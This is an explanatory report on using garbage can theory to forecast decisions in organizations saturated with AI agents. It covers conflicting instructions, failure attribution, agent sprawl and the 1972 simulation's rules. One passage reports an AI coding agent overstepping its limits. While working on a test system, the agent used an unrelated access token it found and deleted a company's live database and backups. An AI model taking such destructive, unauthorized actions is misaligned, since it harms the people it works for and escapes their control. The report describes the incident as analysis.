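# Using garbage can theory to forecast decisions in organizations run through AI agents

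## The garbage can theory and organizations run through AI agents

The garbage can theory explains how organizations make decisions when their goals conflict, their methods are poorly understood and the people who decide keep changing. Its main claim is that what an organization decides depends heavily on which problems, ready-made solutions and people happen to be around when an occasion to decide comes up. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, set out the theory in words and then built a small computer simulation of it. They pictured each occasion for deciding as a garbage can into which people throw whatever problems and solutions they are carrying.

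Garbage can theory originally described organizations run by people. Some companies now give much of the same work to AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to pursue a task over many steps without needing approval for each one. When agents open tickets, propose fixes and approve one another's changes, it would be useful to forecast what the organization will decide and what it will leave unresolved. Garbage can theory is a natural candidate because it focuses on timing and attention, so a forecaster can use it without first working out what the people or agents want.

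### The puzzle in the universities

Cohen and colleagues drew mainly on seven recent studies of universities, three of them their own. They found that universities made choices but often left unsolved the problems people had raised in connection with them. Some of those problems were eventually solved, but seldom by the choice people had first tied them to. A choice that should have needed little effort could attract many issues, and then nobody could make it until those issues had moved elsewhere.

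Cohen and colleagues thought this followed from the conditions under which such committees work, rather than from incompetence or stalling. Their simulation contains no stalling or bad faith, yet the simulated organization made, on average, nine of its ten choices and left about twelve of its twenty problems unsolved.

The evidence behind the theory was narrow. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" based the theory on studies of universities and then used universities to illustrate it, so the theory fits universities partly because it was built from them. The paper claimed only "some face validity" for what its simulation implied about American colleges short of money.

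### Organized anarchy and the four streams

Garbage can theory describes decisions in what Cohen and colleagues called organized anarchies, which are organizations, or parts of organizations, with inconsistent preferences, poorly understood methods and changing participation.

An organization has inconsistent preferences ("problematic preferences" in the 1972 wording) when nobody can coherently rank what it wants. Its members hold a loose collection of ideas, some vague and some in conflict, and they often find out what they prefer by acting. For example, a hospital board may want shorter waiting lists, lower costs and more time per patient, but never have said how much of one it would give up for another.

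Garbage can theory calls poorly understood methods "unclear technology". Technology here means the procedures an organization uses to get its work done, not machines. Members do not really know why those procedures work when they do. They rely on trial and error and on what they learned from past accidents.

The last property, "fluid participation", means that people give different amounts of time to different matters. Whether they attend a meeting often has little to do with the matter under discussion, because attendance depends on everything else that competes for their time.

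An organization need not have all of these in full. In their conclusion, Cohen and colleagues described situations that depart from the classical picture of choice in "some or all" of the three ways.

Four streams flow into such a setting. Problems are anything that people inside or outside the organization want attended to, from pay and status to a crisis in the news. Solutions are products that somebody already has, and they often exist before anyone has a use for them. "A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice" gives the example of the computer, describing it as "an answer actively looking for a question" and not something that a payroll office discovers when the need arises. Participants are whoever can put effort into a decision, which here includes AI agents as well as people. Choice opportunities, the garbage cans in the theory's name, are occasions when the organization is expected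 to make a decision, such as signing a contract, filling a post or spending a budget.

Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that the streams are not wholly independent, but each has its own causes. A contract comes up for renewal because somebody set the date three years ago, and a complaint comes up because something broke on Tuesday. If both come up in the same meeting, people will discuss them together. In this theory, the meaning of a choice is the mix of problems that people discuss in connection with it, so the meaning can change several times before anyone decides.

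### One purchase and three ways to decide it

Suppose a company's contract for expense-claim software runs out in March, and the finance director calls a meeting about what to buy next. Within two weeks, the meeting has attracted three complaints. Sales staff say that the company takes six weeks to pay them back. A security engineer wants to get rid of shared passwords. The manager of a branch office is angry that headquarters picks every tool without asking the branches, which has little to do with expense claims, but the manager raises it here because this meeting is already being held. Other people bring solutions. A vendor has a package to sell, and a developer wants somebody to use an approval tool that he or she wrote last year for another purpose.

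Each complaint makes the purchase harder to decide on. Cohen and colleagues treat the effort of deciding as a quantity called *energy*. Participants supply energy and problems require it, so a choice with three problems attached takes more energy than a choice with one. The purchase can then end in one of three ways.

In a decision by resolution, the choice solves at least one problem attached to it. For example, the committee works for five weeks and then buys a package that pays claims in three days. Most people have this case in mind when they think about decisions. If the branch manager gives up halfway and takes the grievance to the annual budget round, the purchase still counts as a resolution, because it fixed the slow repayments. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this convention slightly exaggerates how common resolution is.

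A decision by oversight could happen if the renewal notice instead arrives in a week when everybody with a complaint is busy fighting over an office move. The finance director has a free afternoon, sees a form, and renews the old contract for three years. The complaints were attached to another choice opportunity at the time, not suppressed, and the director had enough energy to decide quickly without them.

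The word "oversight" has two nearly opposite meanings here. In "decision by oversight" it means overlooking something. In writing about AI it nearly always means supervision, as when Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes institutions that rest on assumptions about "the sufficiency of oversight at human speed". A decision by oversight may well be one that no person supervised, so using both senses in the same sentence can confuse readers. Using "human review" for a person's examination of an agent's proposal or action avoids this confusion and lets "oversight" keep the sense it had in 1972.

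The remaining style, decision by flight, begins like the first. The committee discusses all three complaints for two months without reaching a decision. When the chief executive announces a reorganization, the branch manager sees it as a better place to argue about headquarters. The sales staff take their complaint about repayments to the new working group on pay, and the security engineer follows with the complaint about passwords. The two people left at the next meeting have a short agenda and sign the vendor's contract in ten minutes. They could decide because the problems had moved, unsolved, to another choice opportunity, and repayments still take six weeks.

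Flight best explains the university puzzle, but it is easy to mistake for resolution. The minutes show a long discussion of slow repayments followed by a signed contract, so readers will naturally assume that the contract solved the repayment problem. But the same contract might have been signed in all three stories. Telling them apart requires knowing which problems people had attached to the purchase on the day they signed, and what became of each.

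### How this differs from weighing consequences and from bargaining

Most theories of decision making start from goals. Cohen and colleagues thought the standard account, rational choice, often describes decisions in organizations poorly. In that account, an organization lists its alternatives, works out the consequences of each, judges those consequences against its objectives and picks the best. Where people disagree about the objectives, the usual fallback is bargaining, in which each party knows what it wants and they trade until enough of them accept the terms. A price system does something similar through buying and selling. Cohen and colleagues observed that organizations often settle problems without an explicit bargain or a market.

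Forecasters would ask different questions about the expense software depending on how they think organizations make decisions. One who thinks organizations weigh consequences would ask what each package costs and how many hours it saves. One who thinks they bargain would ask who has power over the budget and what those people want in return. One who uses garbage can theory would ask what else is up for decision in March, who will be free, and which complaints people have no better occasion to raise.

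The accounts also predict different results if the renewal date moves from March to May. If people are weighing consequences, the company should buy the same package in May as in March, unless prices or needs have changed. If they are bargaining, they should reach much the same terms unless somebody has gained or lost power. On the garbage can account, the date itself can change the result, because in May the reorganization is over and the branch manager is back in the room. A skilled bargainer will also use timing, for example by scheduling the vote for a day when an opponent is travelling, but does so in pursuit of a known aim, whereas the garbage can account doesn't require anyone to have planned the timing.

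Cohen and colleagues wrote that content, relevance and competence partly determine which problems become attached to which choices, and that timing and workload determine much of the rest. Decisions in their theory are therefore not simply random, though it is easy to overstate the theory that way. They also thought the process was useful because it lets an organization make choices and solve some problems even while its members disagree about goals and are preoccupied with other matters. They added that nobody should try to eliminate the conditions that produce it in pure research or in the family.

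The theory's authors expected it to describe "a portion of almost any organization's activities" and said that it would not describe all of them. The same company may choose its software through a garbage can process and run its payroll by strict routine. Scholars have disputed the theory's worth, but an orderly payroll office does not refute it, nor does one chaotic meeting show that it applies to the whole firm.

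### Organizations saturated with AI agents

In this report, an organization is *saturated* with AI agents when, across most of its functions, agents carry out most of the steps in opening, doing, approving and closing work, while people set the goals and examine some of the results. A company whose staff all use a chatbot to draft their emails is not saturated, because people still carry out most of those steps.

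Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (24 June 2026) gives the clearest first-hand description of work like this, though Anthropic sells the agents. It describes agents that share the daily maintenance of a codebase. They sort incoming feedback, plan, write code, review changes and report on progress, each on its own schedule. In one case, an engineering leader took over a team with a large backlog. One set of agents read every item, checked whether anyone was working on it, and scored each unowned item for complexity. Another set wrote the code changes for items of low and medium complexity. At first, people reviewed every decision the agents made. Later they taught the agents to refer only those that needed human input, and over time the leader handed over more complex changes and spent less time guiding the agents.

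Agents in this account also start their own work. Anthropic says its most important agents are the ones that suggest new projects, and people choose which agents may do so. One agent proposed new wording for the error messages that new users see, and more users completed the set-up the following week. Elsewhere in the company, engineers assigned agents 500 bug fixes to handle independently. Human attention is the scarce resource, so some staff keep an agent whose only job is to decide which messages deserve a person's time.

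It is a vendor's advice piece, so it leans towards cases that went well, and much of its advice, such as writing down the goal and giving every agent a defined role, would make a team less like an organized anarchy. Still, the work it describes is easy to put in the terms of the 1972 garbage can model. A customer reports that invoices go out with the wrong date. An agent opens a ticket, which is a record in tracking software that a person or an agent will have to deal with. The ticket is a choice opportunity and the wrong date is the problem, and it is useful to keep the two separate. A second agent proposes a fix it already has, which is a solution. A third checks the fix, approves it and closes the ticket.

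If the dates are now correct, the decision was made by resolution. If the checking agent instead finds a similar ticket, marks this one as a duplicate and closes it, the decision is by flight, because the problem has moved to the other ticket unsolved. If an agent approves a routine software update within seconds of its arrival, before anyone has connected the update with the wrong dates, the decision is by oversight. The company's statistics record all three as closed items. Agents may make many decisions by oversight, because these require spare energy at the moment a choice comes up, and agents can be on duty at all hours.

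Agents can also open choices faster than they close them. In one test Anthropic published in August, a team of 80 agents spent twelve hours building a computer game in a shared codebase. With two older models, the agents opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposed changes awaiting acceptance) and got few of them accepted. Agents on newer models got most of theirs accepted, so such a backlog depends on the model as well as team size.

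### How large agent teams are in late 2026

Laboratories assemble the largest teams of agents for a single task and then disband them. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, reports that about 10,000 agents working at the same time solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow. It took them about 88 hours and 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's staff had begun with several problems, and moved agents from the others to this one when a related result made it look the most promising. On 9 November, Martin (2026) reported in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* that one lead agent and 999 helpers had written a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. They used a shared database to claim tasks, swap notes and log finished work.

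These teams show how many agents can now work together, but they are weak evidence about garbage can theory. Each team had a single goal, fixed in writing, and used proof-checking software to determine whether the agents had reached it. Nobody could bring in an unrelated problem. Even when agents at OpenAI moved between problems, people had ordered the move for a stated reason.

For agents spread through a firm, the useful figures count agents or companies rather than the size of a team. Microsoft (2026) announced on 17 November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365, a product for keeping track of them, since its launch in May. A registered agent may be idle, so the figure doesn't measure how much agents decide. The way these agents are created is more relevant to the theory. In Microsoft's example, a sales team builds its agents on one company's platform,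 a data team on a second and the developers on a third, and each platform may keep its own record. Microsoft lists the ownership of each agent among the questions that this scale has raised. The question is real even though Microsoft sells the tool meant to answer it.

Saturation is still uncommon. EconoTimes' *Genpact Survey Finds AI Use Far Exceeds Financial Tracking*, of 13 November, reports that 79% of respondents to a survey by the business services company Genpact had AI agents in production, but only 20% used them broadly and consistently across functions. The share of saturated organizations is probably below 20%, since a firm can use agents everywhere and still have people approve and close the work. Some early adopters are not heading toward saturation. Lazzaro (2026), in *Agentic AI early adopters have failed, pivoted, and learned these 3 lessons*, found that Adobe, Salesforce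 and two other large companies were learning that agents produce good results when a firm deploys fewer of them, on better chosen targets. For many firms, then, a forecast about saturation concerns one or two departments, or a state the firm may reach later or never.

### What a forecast has to state

In a department that does meet the definition, a forecaster with the list of open tickets on the first day of a quarter can use garbage can theory to forecast the quarter as a whole. The theory can't be used to predict how a particular ticket will end, because that depends on coincidences nobody can foresee on that day. A forecast for the whole quarter requires answers to three questions.

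A forecaster can estimate what share of the decisions will solve a problem, but the count of closed tickets does not measure this, as the duplicate invoice ticket shows. The forecast might be that the department will close 2,000 tickets and that between 50% and 65% of the closures will have removed the reported fault. The rest will be decisions by flight or oversight, which are worth forecasting separately because they need different remedies. Flight leaves somebody with an unsolved problem. After a decision by oversight, people may find out only later that a choice they cared about has already been made.

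A forecaster has to name the kinds of problem most likely to be left unsolved. In Anthropic's backlog, the agents that wrote the code began by taking only items of low and medium complexity. If nobody else picks up the hard items, a rule like that will leave only those, even though the department's closure rate will look excellent. The leader in that case later gave the agents harder work, so the forecaster also has to judge whether the next department will do the same.

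An organization chart shows who is entitled to decide, but the people who put any effort into a decision may be a very different group. For a saturated department, the figure to forecast is the reviewed share, the fraction of agents' proposals that a person examines before they take effect. This share can fall without anybody deciding that it should, because proposals can multiply without any increase in reviewers' hours. This possibility connects garbage can theory, an old theory of university committees, with present worries about a gradual loss of human control.

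## Does the theory fit an organization full of AI agents?

Before running any model, a forecaster should check whether the department behaves like an organized anarchy. The three properties can appear in only one part of an organization and only part of the time, so the check should cover one department over one period, such as a quarter. Cohen and colleagues set no threshold for how much confusion or turnover is enough, so the forecaster has to use judgement. But agents leave written instructions, logs, and start and stop times, so they are easier to check than a university committee.

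### Conflicting instructions

People tell agents much of what the organization wants through instruction files, which an agent loads at the start of each session. The organization's preferences are inconsistent if those instructions conflict and nobody can say which should take priority.

Conflicting instructions of some kind are common. *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 instruction files from popular open-source projects. A language model flagged 28 files as self-contradictory, and one of the researchers confirmed 16 by hand. For example, one file listed a folder for new components and later listed a different one. According to Anthropic's documentation, its Claude models may choose arbitrarily between contradictory rules.

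A contradiction like that is weak evidence about preferences. Somebody probably moved a folder and forgot to change a line, and everyone on the project would name the same folder if asked. Many files are old. *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files* (2026) found that 40.4% had only one recorded modification. It also compared pairs of files from the same project and found that fewer than half covered the same part of the code, so two files may differ because they cover parts with different needs.

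The forecaster should therefore look only at instructions that cover the same work, and count the contradictions where the people responsible disagree about which instruction should take priority. A second sign is how often the change log shows one agent undoing another's work. If a marketing agent keeps adding a pop-up to a web page and a performance agent keeps removing it, the company has probably never decided whether it prefers sign-ups or speed.

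This property is absent when agents follow a ranking of goals. A translation department, for example, might put accuracy before speed and speed before cost. The 1972 simulation assumes that problems have no order of priority except what the organization's structure imposes, so a ranking that agents follow contradicts that assumption.

### Results nobody can trace to a cause

To check how well a department understands its methods, the forecaster can randomly sample last quarter's failures and count how many have a confirmed cause. A cause is confirmed if somebody changed the suspected step and the failure stopped, so a ticket marked "fixed by restarting the agent" doesn't count.

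Tracing failures is hard even with good records. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines 220 failed runs from three agent systems, with full records of what each agent received and produced. Experts marked the agent responsible for each failure and the earliest step at which failure became inevitable. An AI tool that could search the full record identified the right agent 65.9% of the time but the right step only 30.3% of the time. Letting the tool re-run the work from a suspected step raised its accuracy on steps to 33.3%.

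Newer models do better at naming the agent responsible for a failure. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on transcripts averaging 29 steps. It named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. The transcripts include the agents' outputs but not their inputs, so a current model with the full record would probably score higher.

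These figures measure AI tools, not human investigators. The experts who worked with Chen and colleagues eventually agreed on a cause for every run, although at first they often disagreed about the step. People can usually find the cause with enough effort, but in a department with poorly understood methods, nobody makes that effort. People reword an agent's instructions, try again, and keep whatever seems to work.

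The property does not hold where an automatic check can locate the error. If agents convert files between formats, a test can identify the file and line that broke. Proof-checking software did the same for the agent teams that wrote mathematical proofs.

### Agents started, stopped and reassigned

To check whether participation is fluid, the forecaster can list the agents that worked on each kind of decision in the first month of the quarter and count how many still did in the third. The reasons agents left matter as much as the number, because participation is fluid in the theory's sense when agents leave to meet demands elsewhere, not when they leave because their work is finished.

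Many companies would struggle to draw up that list. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), a non-profit, 82% of enterprises had AI agents they did not know about. The security company Token Security commissioned the survey, which drew 418 responses from IT and security staff, according to *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds* (Salivio, 2026). IBM's *AI agent sprawl* reports that only 18% of organizations keep a current and complete inventory of their agents.

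An unknown agent may still be a steady participant. It may have produced the same sales report every night for two years. Frequent starts and stops can also make participation look more fluid than it is. A company might start 500 copies of an invoicing agent on the last day of the month and stop them the next morning. Every copy has the same instructions, and the number of copies follows the number of invoices, so participation is steadier than in most human teams. The forecaster should count roles rather than copies, and conclude that participation is not fluid where the same roles stay on the same work.

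People are participants too, and they may be less predictable than the agents. In Aquino (2026), *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, James Cook of IBM discusses an agent that explains a company's parental leave policy, works out who is eligible, suggests a plan and files the request. If the agent makes a mistake, handling it could fall to human resources, IT, compliance or whoever owns the process. Unless the company has decided this beforehand, the mistake may go to whoever has time that week.

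### Cheap solutions and unexpected access

The best argument that the theory fits is that agents increase the supply of solutions. Cohen and colleagues observed that people often don't know what the question is until they know the answer. Their example was the computer, but computers were expensive in 1972, so few people had one to promote. A developer with an agent can now build a working approval tool in an afternoon, before anybody has asked for one. When a department has more finished tools than its staff have time to consider, it may well adopt whichever one was at hand when a decision came up.

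The argument that garbage can theory fits is strongest where agents propose work nobody requested, as some of Anthropic's do. Solutions that are easy to produce are not enough for the theory to apply. If a manager asks ten agents for ten designs of the same form and picks the best, the department has plenty of solutions, but the manager has already matched them to a problem.

Agents may also take part in decisions that nobody meant to open to them. On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. The company's founder described the events in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* (Crane, 2026).

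The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a test copy of the system. When it found login details that did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which works like a password for software, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains and had not known that it could also delete live data. The agent's single command deleted the database and its backups within nine seconds.

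The outage lasted more than 30 hours, and Crane confirmed two days after the incident that the data had been recovered (Farrant, 2026, *An AI agent deleted a company’s entire database in 9 seconds*). Railway, which hosted the database, gave its own account in Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Both sides agree that the token had far more power than its job required. Crane said Railway offered no token with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab said it did, but admitted that Railway had not made clear which one to choose. Railway now delays such deletions by 48 hours so that customers can undo them.

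In garbage can theory, the decision structure determines which participants may take part in which choice opportunities. Crane had meant the agent to work on the test system, but it could take part in any decision the token authorized, including whether to delete the live database. A forecaster should therefore infer the decision structure from the credentials that agents can reach, and treat the written policy as a statement of intent.

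The incident doesn't show that PocketOS was an organized anarchy. A badly scoped token is enough to explain it, and nothing in either account suggests that people at PocketOS disagreed about their goals. Crane also published a "confession" in which the agent listed the safety rules it had broken. This is poor evidence of why the agent acted, because the model wrote it afterwards, on request.

### Clear goals, fixed permissions and complete logs

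The theory might not fit, because agents can be far more orderly than a committee. A manager can give an agent one explicit goal, software can enforce its permissions, and a log can record every step it takes. A department run like this should have consistent preferences, stable participation and methods it can inspect, which is the opposite of an organized anarchy.

Most agents that researchers have studied in real use are closer to this picture. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 deployed systems. In 68% of the systems, agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 16 of the 20 teams had laid out the workflow in advance. The data end in November 2025, and agents can now work alone for much longer. But *From Assistance to Agency* (May 2026), a review of agents that help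 build and release software, describes much the same arrangement, in which agents propose changes and people decide whether to accept them. The review found no publicly documented system that gave agents control of the release process itself without human approval.

This is a good reason to expect the theory to fit most companies poorly today. It is less convincing for a saturated department, where agents also open, approve and close the work.

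A department's goals can conflict even when each agent's goal is clear. The marketing agent and the performance agent may each have a clear instruction and still keep undoing each other's work. The forecaster has to find out whether anybody has ranked the two goals.

Permissions control which actions an agent can take, but whether an action is right often depends on what happened earlier. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) makes this point about company workflows, where the same final action can follow policy in one case and break it in another. For example, an agent with permission to pay refunds might pay one that a manager refused the day before. A department that restricts its agents can still fit the theory, since the 1972 model takes rules about access as one of its inputs. It falls outside the theory only when the restrictions are so tight that each problem has one place to go and one set of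 participants to deal with it.

The results from Chen and colleagues show that a complete log can still fall far short of an explanation. Many companies don't have complete logs anyway. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that 43% of organizations run agents under shared accounts and 31% let agents use a person's identity. Most can't clearly distinguish agents' actions from people's.

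Human approval is often the main safeguard in these systems, and how well the theory fits depends partly on what else the approver has to do. A product manager who approves agents' proposals between meetings is much like the busy committee members described in the original 1972 theory, while someone who approves proposals all day is a stable participant.

### Mollick's argument that the mess may not matter

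Another objection is that agents will cope even if companies are as messy as the theory holds. The management scholar Ethan Mollick explored this idea in *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can*, a July 2025 essay in the newsletter One Useful Thing.

Mollick begins with research by Ruthanne Huising on teams that mapped how their companies really worked. The teams found duplicated effort and whole processes whose output nobody used. When a manager took one chief executive through the map, the executive admitted that things were worse than expected. Mollick questions the common assumption that companies must draw such a map before they can automate the work.

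The argument relies on the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's 2019 observation that AI systems built on human expertise tend to lose to general methods with more computing power. Chess programmers spent decades coding what good players know, and then AlphaZero learned to beat the best players by playing against itself. Mollick suggests that the same may happen in office work. If developers train agents on the quality of finished work, a company only has to define a good sales report, and the agents will find their own way through its undocumented processes.

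Mollick tested this on a single task, making a chart that compared the chess ratings of the best humans and computers. Manus, an agent whose makers had given it detailed instructions on how to work, produced a chart and a spreadsheet with errors. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI had trained on outcomes, found better sources and produced a spreadsheet that worked. One task is thin evidence, and Mollick doesn't treat it as decisive. His essay ends with the possibility that "the Garbage Can wins", meaning that companies may prove too intricate for agents that don't understand them.

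Gupta, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more demanding test in *World of Workflows*. They built a simulated company IT system with 55 automatic workflows that agents couldn't see. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. The employee now has more than three items, so one workflow lowers their security clearance. The lower clearance triggers another workflow, which takes equipment away. The agent sees only a message that its command succeeded.

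Agents in this system often broke rules without noticing. When Gupta and colleagues gave them a record of every change to the database, the agents completed up to seven times as many tasks. The record did not include the workflows' rules, so the agents improved without a process map, which partly supports Mollick. But they needed to see the consequences of their actions. Gupta and colleagues note that many companies can't easily provide such records because they are costly and need special access.

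The models in that test are now old, and later ones have closed part of the gap. *Era by Eon* (2026), a benchmark published in September, found that strong agents now score about the same on questions they can answer by calculating from company data. It added questions that depend on facts the data don't contain. Process maps may still help supply such facts. *From Process Models to Composable Agentic Workflows* (2026) argues that a company's stored process descriptions contain knowledge that a general model is unlikely to have learned in training.

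Even if Mollick is right about maps, his argument assumes that the company can define success. Where people already agree on what a good result is, their preferences are fairly consistent, and garbage can theory was a doubtful choice from the start. If half the managers want a release that attracts new users and the other half want one that never crashes, developers have no agreed outcome to train on. Mollick also expects the agents' routes through the company to be more opaque than the ones people use now, so staff would understand the company's methods less than they do today. He accepts that the garbage can would remain, though companies may no longer need to sort through it before putting agents to work.

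### A claims-processing line

Suppose an insurer uses agents to handle claims for damaged cars. They read each claim, check it against the policy, calculate the payment and pay anything below £2,000. A person decides the rest. A forecaster wants to know how many claims will still be open at the end of the quarter, and looks at the previous quarter's records.

The agents work from 140 instructions, three pairs of which conflict. For each pair, the head of claims and the head of fraud agree on which instruction takes priority. In a sample of 50 wrong payments, staff traced 46 to a misread form or a faulty rule, and those errors stopped once staff had corrected the cause. The same five agent roles worked on claims all quarter, with extra copies added after a hailstorm. Each claim has its own file, and nobody can use a claim for a dented door to raise a complaint about the company's offices.

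Garbage can theory fits this claims-processing line badly. A queueing model, which predicts backlogs from how fast work arrives and how long it takes, would give the forecaster better predictions. But if the insurer holds a meeting about raising the £2,000 limit, the finance, fraud and customer service teams may all bring their own grievances, and the theory could describe that meeting well.

### A product group with many agent-run projects

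Suppose a software company's product group has six managers and 40 projects, and agents do most of the work on each. The forecaster finds 60 pairs of instructions that cover the same work. Fourteen pairs conflict, and in 11 of those the managers disagree about which instruction should take priority. Agents undid one another's changes 70 times during the quarter.

Staff confirmed a cause for only 18 of 50 failed changes. For the others, somebody reworded the instructions and tried again. Of the 30 agent roles in the first month, 12 were still on the same project in the third month. Most of the others had moved because a customer wanted a demonstration or another manager had an urgent request. A complaint about slow search results could go to any of five projects, and several such complaints had passed through three of them.

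The theory may fit well here. The goals conflict, the methods are largely trial and error, and both agents and problems move between projects for reasons that have little to do with the work. A forecast based only on each project's plan would probably miss the complaints that keep moving between projects without anyone solving them.

The theory could also stop fitting quickly, because all these agents belong to one company. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that business units tend to automate their work independently, but a single organization can put all its agents under shared goals and rules. If the head of the group ranks the managers' goals in the third week and reserves agents for each project, much of the conflict and movement could stop. The forecaster would then have to repeat the test on the new records before relying on a forecast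 made in the first week.

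## How the 1972 simulation works, step by step

The product group with 40 agent-run projects may well be an organized anarchy, but a forecaster needs a model to estimate how many of its decisions will solve a problem. Cohen and colleagues printed theirs at the end of the 1972 paper as six pages of Fortran, a programming language. The model's rules are simple enough to follow by hand.

The program does not model what a meeting is about. It reduces problems and participants to amounts of energy, which add up at each choice opportunity, or "choice". Participants have no conflicting goals. *Garbage Can in the Lab* (Knudsen, Warglien and Yi, 2012) describes the simulation as a coordination problem in which participants must put enough effort into the same choice to finish it, but none of them knows where the others will go next.

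### The set-up

Every run has 10 choices, 10 participants, 20 problems and 20 periods. A period has no fixed length, so a forecaster can treat it as a day or a week. One choice opens and two problems arrive in each of the first 10 periods. Nothing new arrives in the last 10, when the organization can work on whatever is left. All participants are present throughout.

Each choice, problem and participant has a number, and a lower number means greater importance. The numbers affect the simulation only through the rules about which problems and participants may go to which choices, and through how energy is distributed among participants.

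The simulation stores those rules in two tables of ones and zeros. The access structure has a row for each problem and a column for each choice, with a 1 wherever the problem may go to that choice. The decision structure is the same kind of table, with participants in place of problems. Cohen and colleagues used three forms of each table.

| Form | Access structure | Decision structure |
|---|---|---|
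| Unsegmented | Any problem may go to any choice | Any participant may work on any choice |
| Hierarchical | Problems 1 and 2 may go to all ten choices, problems 3 and 4 to choices 2 to 10, and so on down to problems 19 and 20, which may go only to choice 10 | Participant 1 may work on all ten choices, participant 2 on choices 2 to 10, and so on down to participant 10, who may work only on choice 10 |
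| Specialized | Problems 1 and 2 may go only to choice 1, problems 3 and 4 only to choice 2, and so on | Participant 1 may work only on choice 1, participant 2 only on choice 2, and so on |

If both structures are hierarchical, choice 1 is the most exclusive. Only problems 1 and 2 can reach it, and only participant 1 can work on it. Real organizations mix these forms, and a forecaster can enter any pattern of ones and zeros.

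### Energy and load

The ten participants together supply 5.5 units of energy in each period. Cohen and colleagues distribute this total in three ways. In the first, every participant has 0.55 units. In the second, the most important participant has 1.0, the next 0.9, and so on down to 0.1. The third reverses that order, so the most important participant has 0.1.

Over 20 periods the participants supply 5.5 × 20 = 110 units of energy. The program multiplies this by the solution coefficient, which Cohen and colleagues set at 0.6, so the effective energy is 66 units. They also tried varying the coefficient between 0.1 and 1 during the run, though for only one combination of arrival orders, and the results agreed with their conclusions.

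The energy available is the same in every run, so the load depends on how much energy each problem needs.

| Load | Energy needed per problem | Needed for all 20 problems | Net energy load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1.1 | 22 | 22 − 66 = −44 |
| Moderate | 2.2 | 44 | 44 − 66 = −22 |
| Heavy | 3.3 | 66 | 66 − 66 = 0 |

Even under the heavy load, the organization has exactly enough energy to solve every problem. It usually solves far fewer, because participants spend energy on choices that have no problems attached or that the problems later leave.

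### What the program does in each period

The program sends problems and participants to whichever choice looks closest to completion. It measures this by the *energy deficit*, which is the energy a choice needs minus the energy participants have already spent on it. In each period, the program does the following:

1. It opens the choice and adds the problems that are due.
2. It sends each unsolved problem to the open choice with the smallest deficit, among those the access structure allows.
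3. It sends each participant to the open choice with the smallest deficit, among those the decision structure allows.
4. For each open choice, it adds up the energy that the attached problems need, and adds this period's effective energy to the total already spent there.
5. It closes every choice where the energy spent is at least the energy needed, and counts any problems attached to it as solved.

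Both moves use the deficits from the end of the previous period, so participants respond to where the problems were, not to where they are going. Because participants all follow the same rule, they are likely to crowd together. Bendor, Moe and Shotts reran the program in *Recycling the Garbage Can* (2001) and objected that its participants move in lockstep.

When a problem leaves a choice, the energy needed to make that choice falls by the amount the problem required, but the energy a participant has already spent on the choice still counts after the participant leaves. A choice can therefore become easy to make because its problems have left, which is how the model produces decisions by flight.

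In both flight and oversight, no problem is attached to the choice when it closes, so the forecaster has to record which problems were ever attached to each choice to tell the two apart.

The Fortran listing makes two adjustments to the deficit. When it compares a problem's current choice with another one, it adds the problem's own energy requirement to the other choice's deficit, since the problem would make that choice harder. When it does the same for a participant, it subtracts the effective energy that participant supplied in the previous period. For a choice *i*, the comparison looks like this:

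- deficit of *i* = energy needed at *i* − energy spent at *i*
- for a problem attached elsewhere: deficit of *i* + the problem's own requirement
- for a participant working elsewhere: deficit of *i* − the participant's own effective energy

The adjustments make problems less likely to move and participants more likely to move. They are easy to miss. In *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, Fioretti and Lomi (2008) quote much of the Fortran in simpler notation but give the rule as the deficit without the adjustments.

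A choice that has just opened has no problems attached, so the program can't yet calculate how much energy the choice needs. The program uses a starting value of 1.1 until it has moved the problems and participants for that period. If two choices tie, it picks the lower-numbered one.

Knudsen and colleagues point out that the 1972 paper doesn't really justify its rule for participants. They interpret the rule as shortsighted behaviour, in which participants work on whatever looks nearly finished and ignore the future and one another's plans.

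### Two agents, two faults and a series of releases

Suppose two AI agents share the job of approving a company's software releases. Each has 0.55 units of energy per period, which the solution coefficient reduces to 0.33, so together they supply 0.66. Two problems arrive in period 1, a slow search page and a log-in that sometimes fails, and each needs 1.1 units. The access structure and the decision structure are both unsegmented.

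The arithmetic is easiest with the plain deficit, without the two adjustments. In period 1, the first release opens, and the program sends both problems and both agents to it. The release needs 2.2 and has received 0.66, so its deficit is 1.54.

If another release opens in period 2, its starting value gives it a deficit of only 1.1. The problems and agents all move there, and the first release closes by flight. The second release now needs 2.2 and has received 0.66, so when a third opens in period 3, the problems and agents move again. As long as a new release opens every period, this repeats, and the company keeps approving releases without fixing the log-in.

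If a release opens only every second period, the agents spend 1.32 on the first release in periods 1 and 2, which reduces its deficit to 0.88. The second release opens in period 3 with a larger deficit, 1.1, so the problems and agents stay with the first. By the end of period 4, the agents have spent 2.64 on the first release, more than the 2.2 it needs, so it closes by resolution and both faults are removed.

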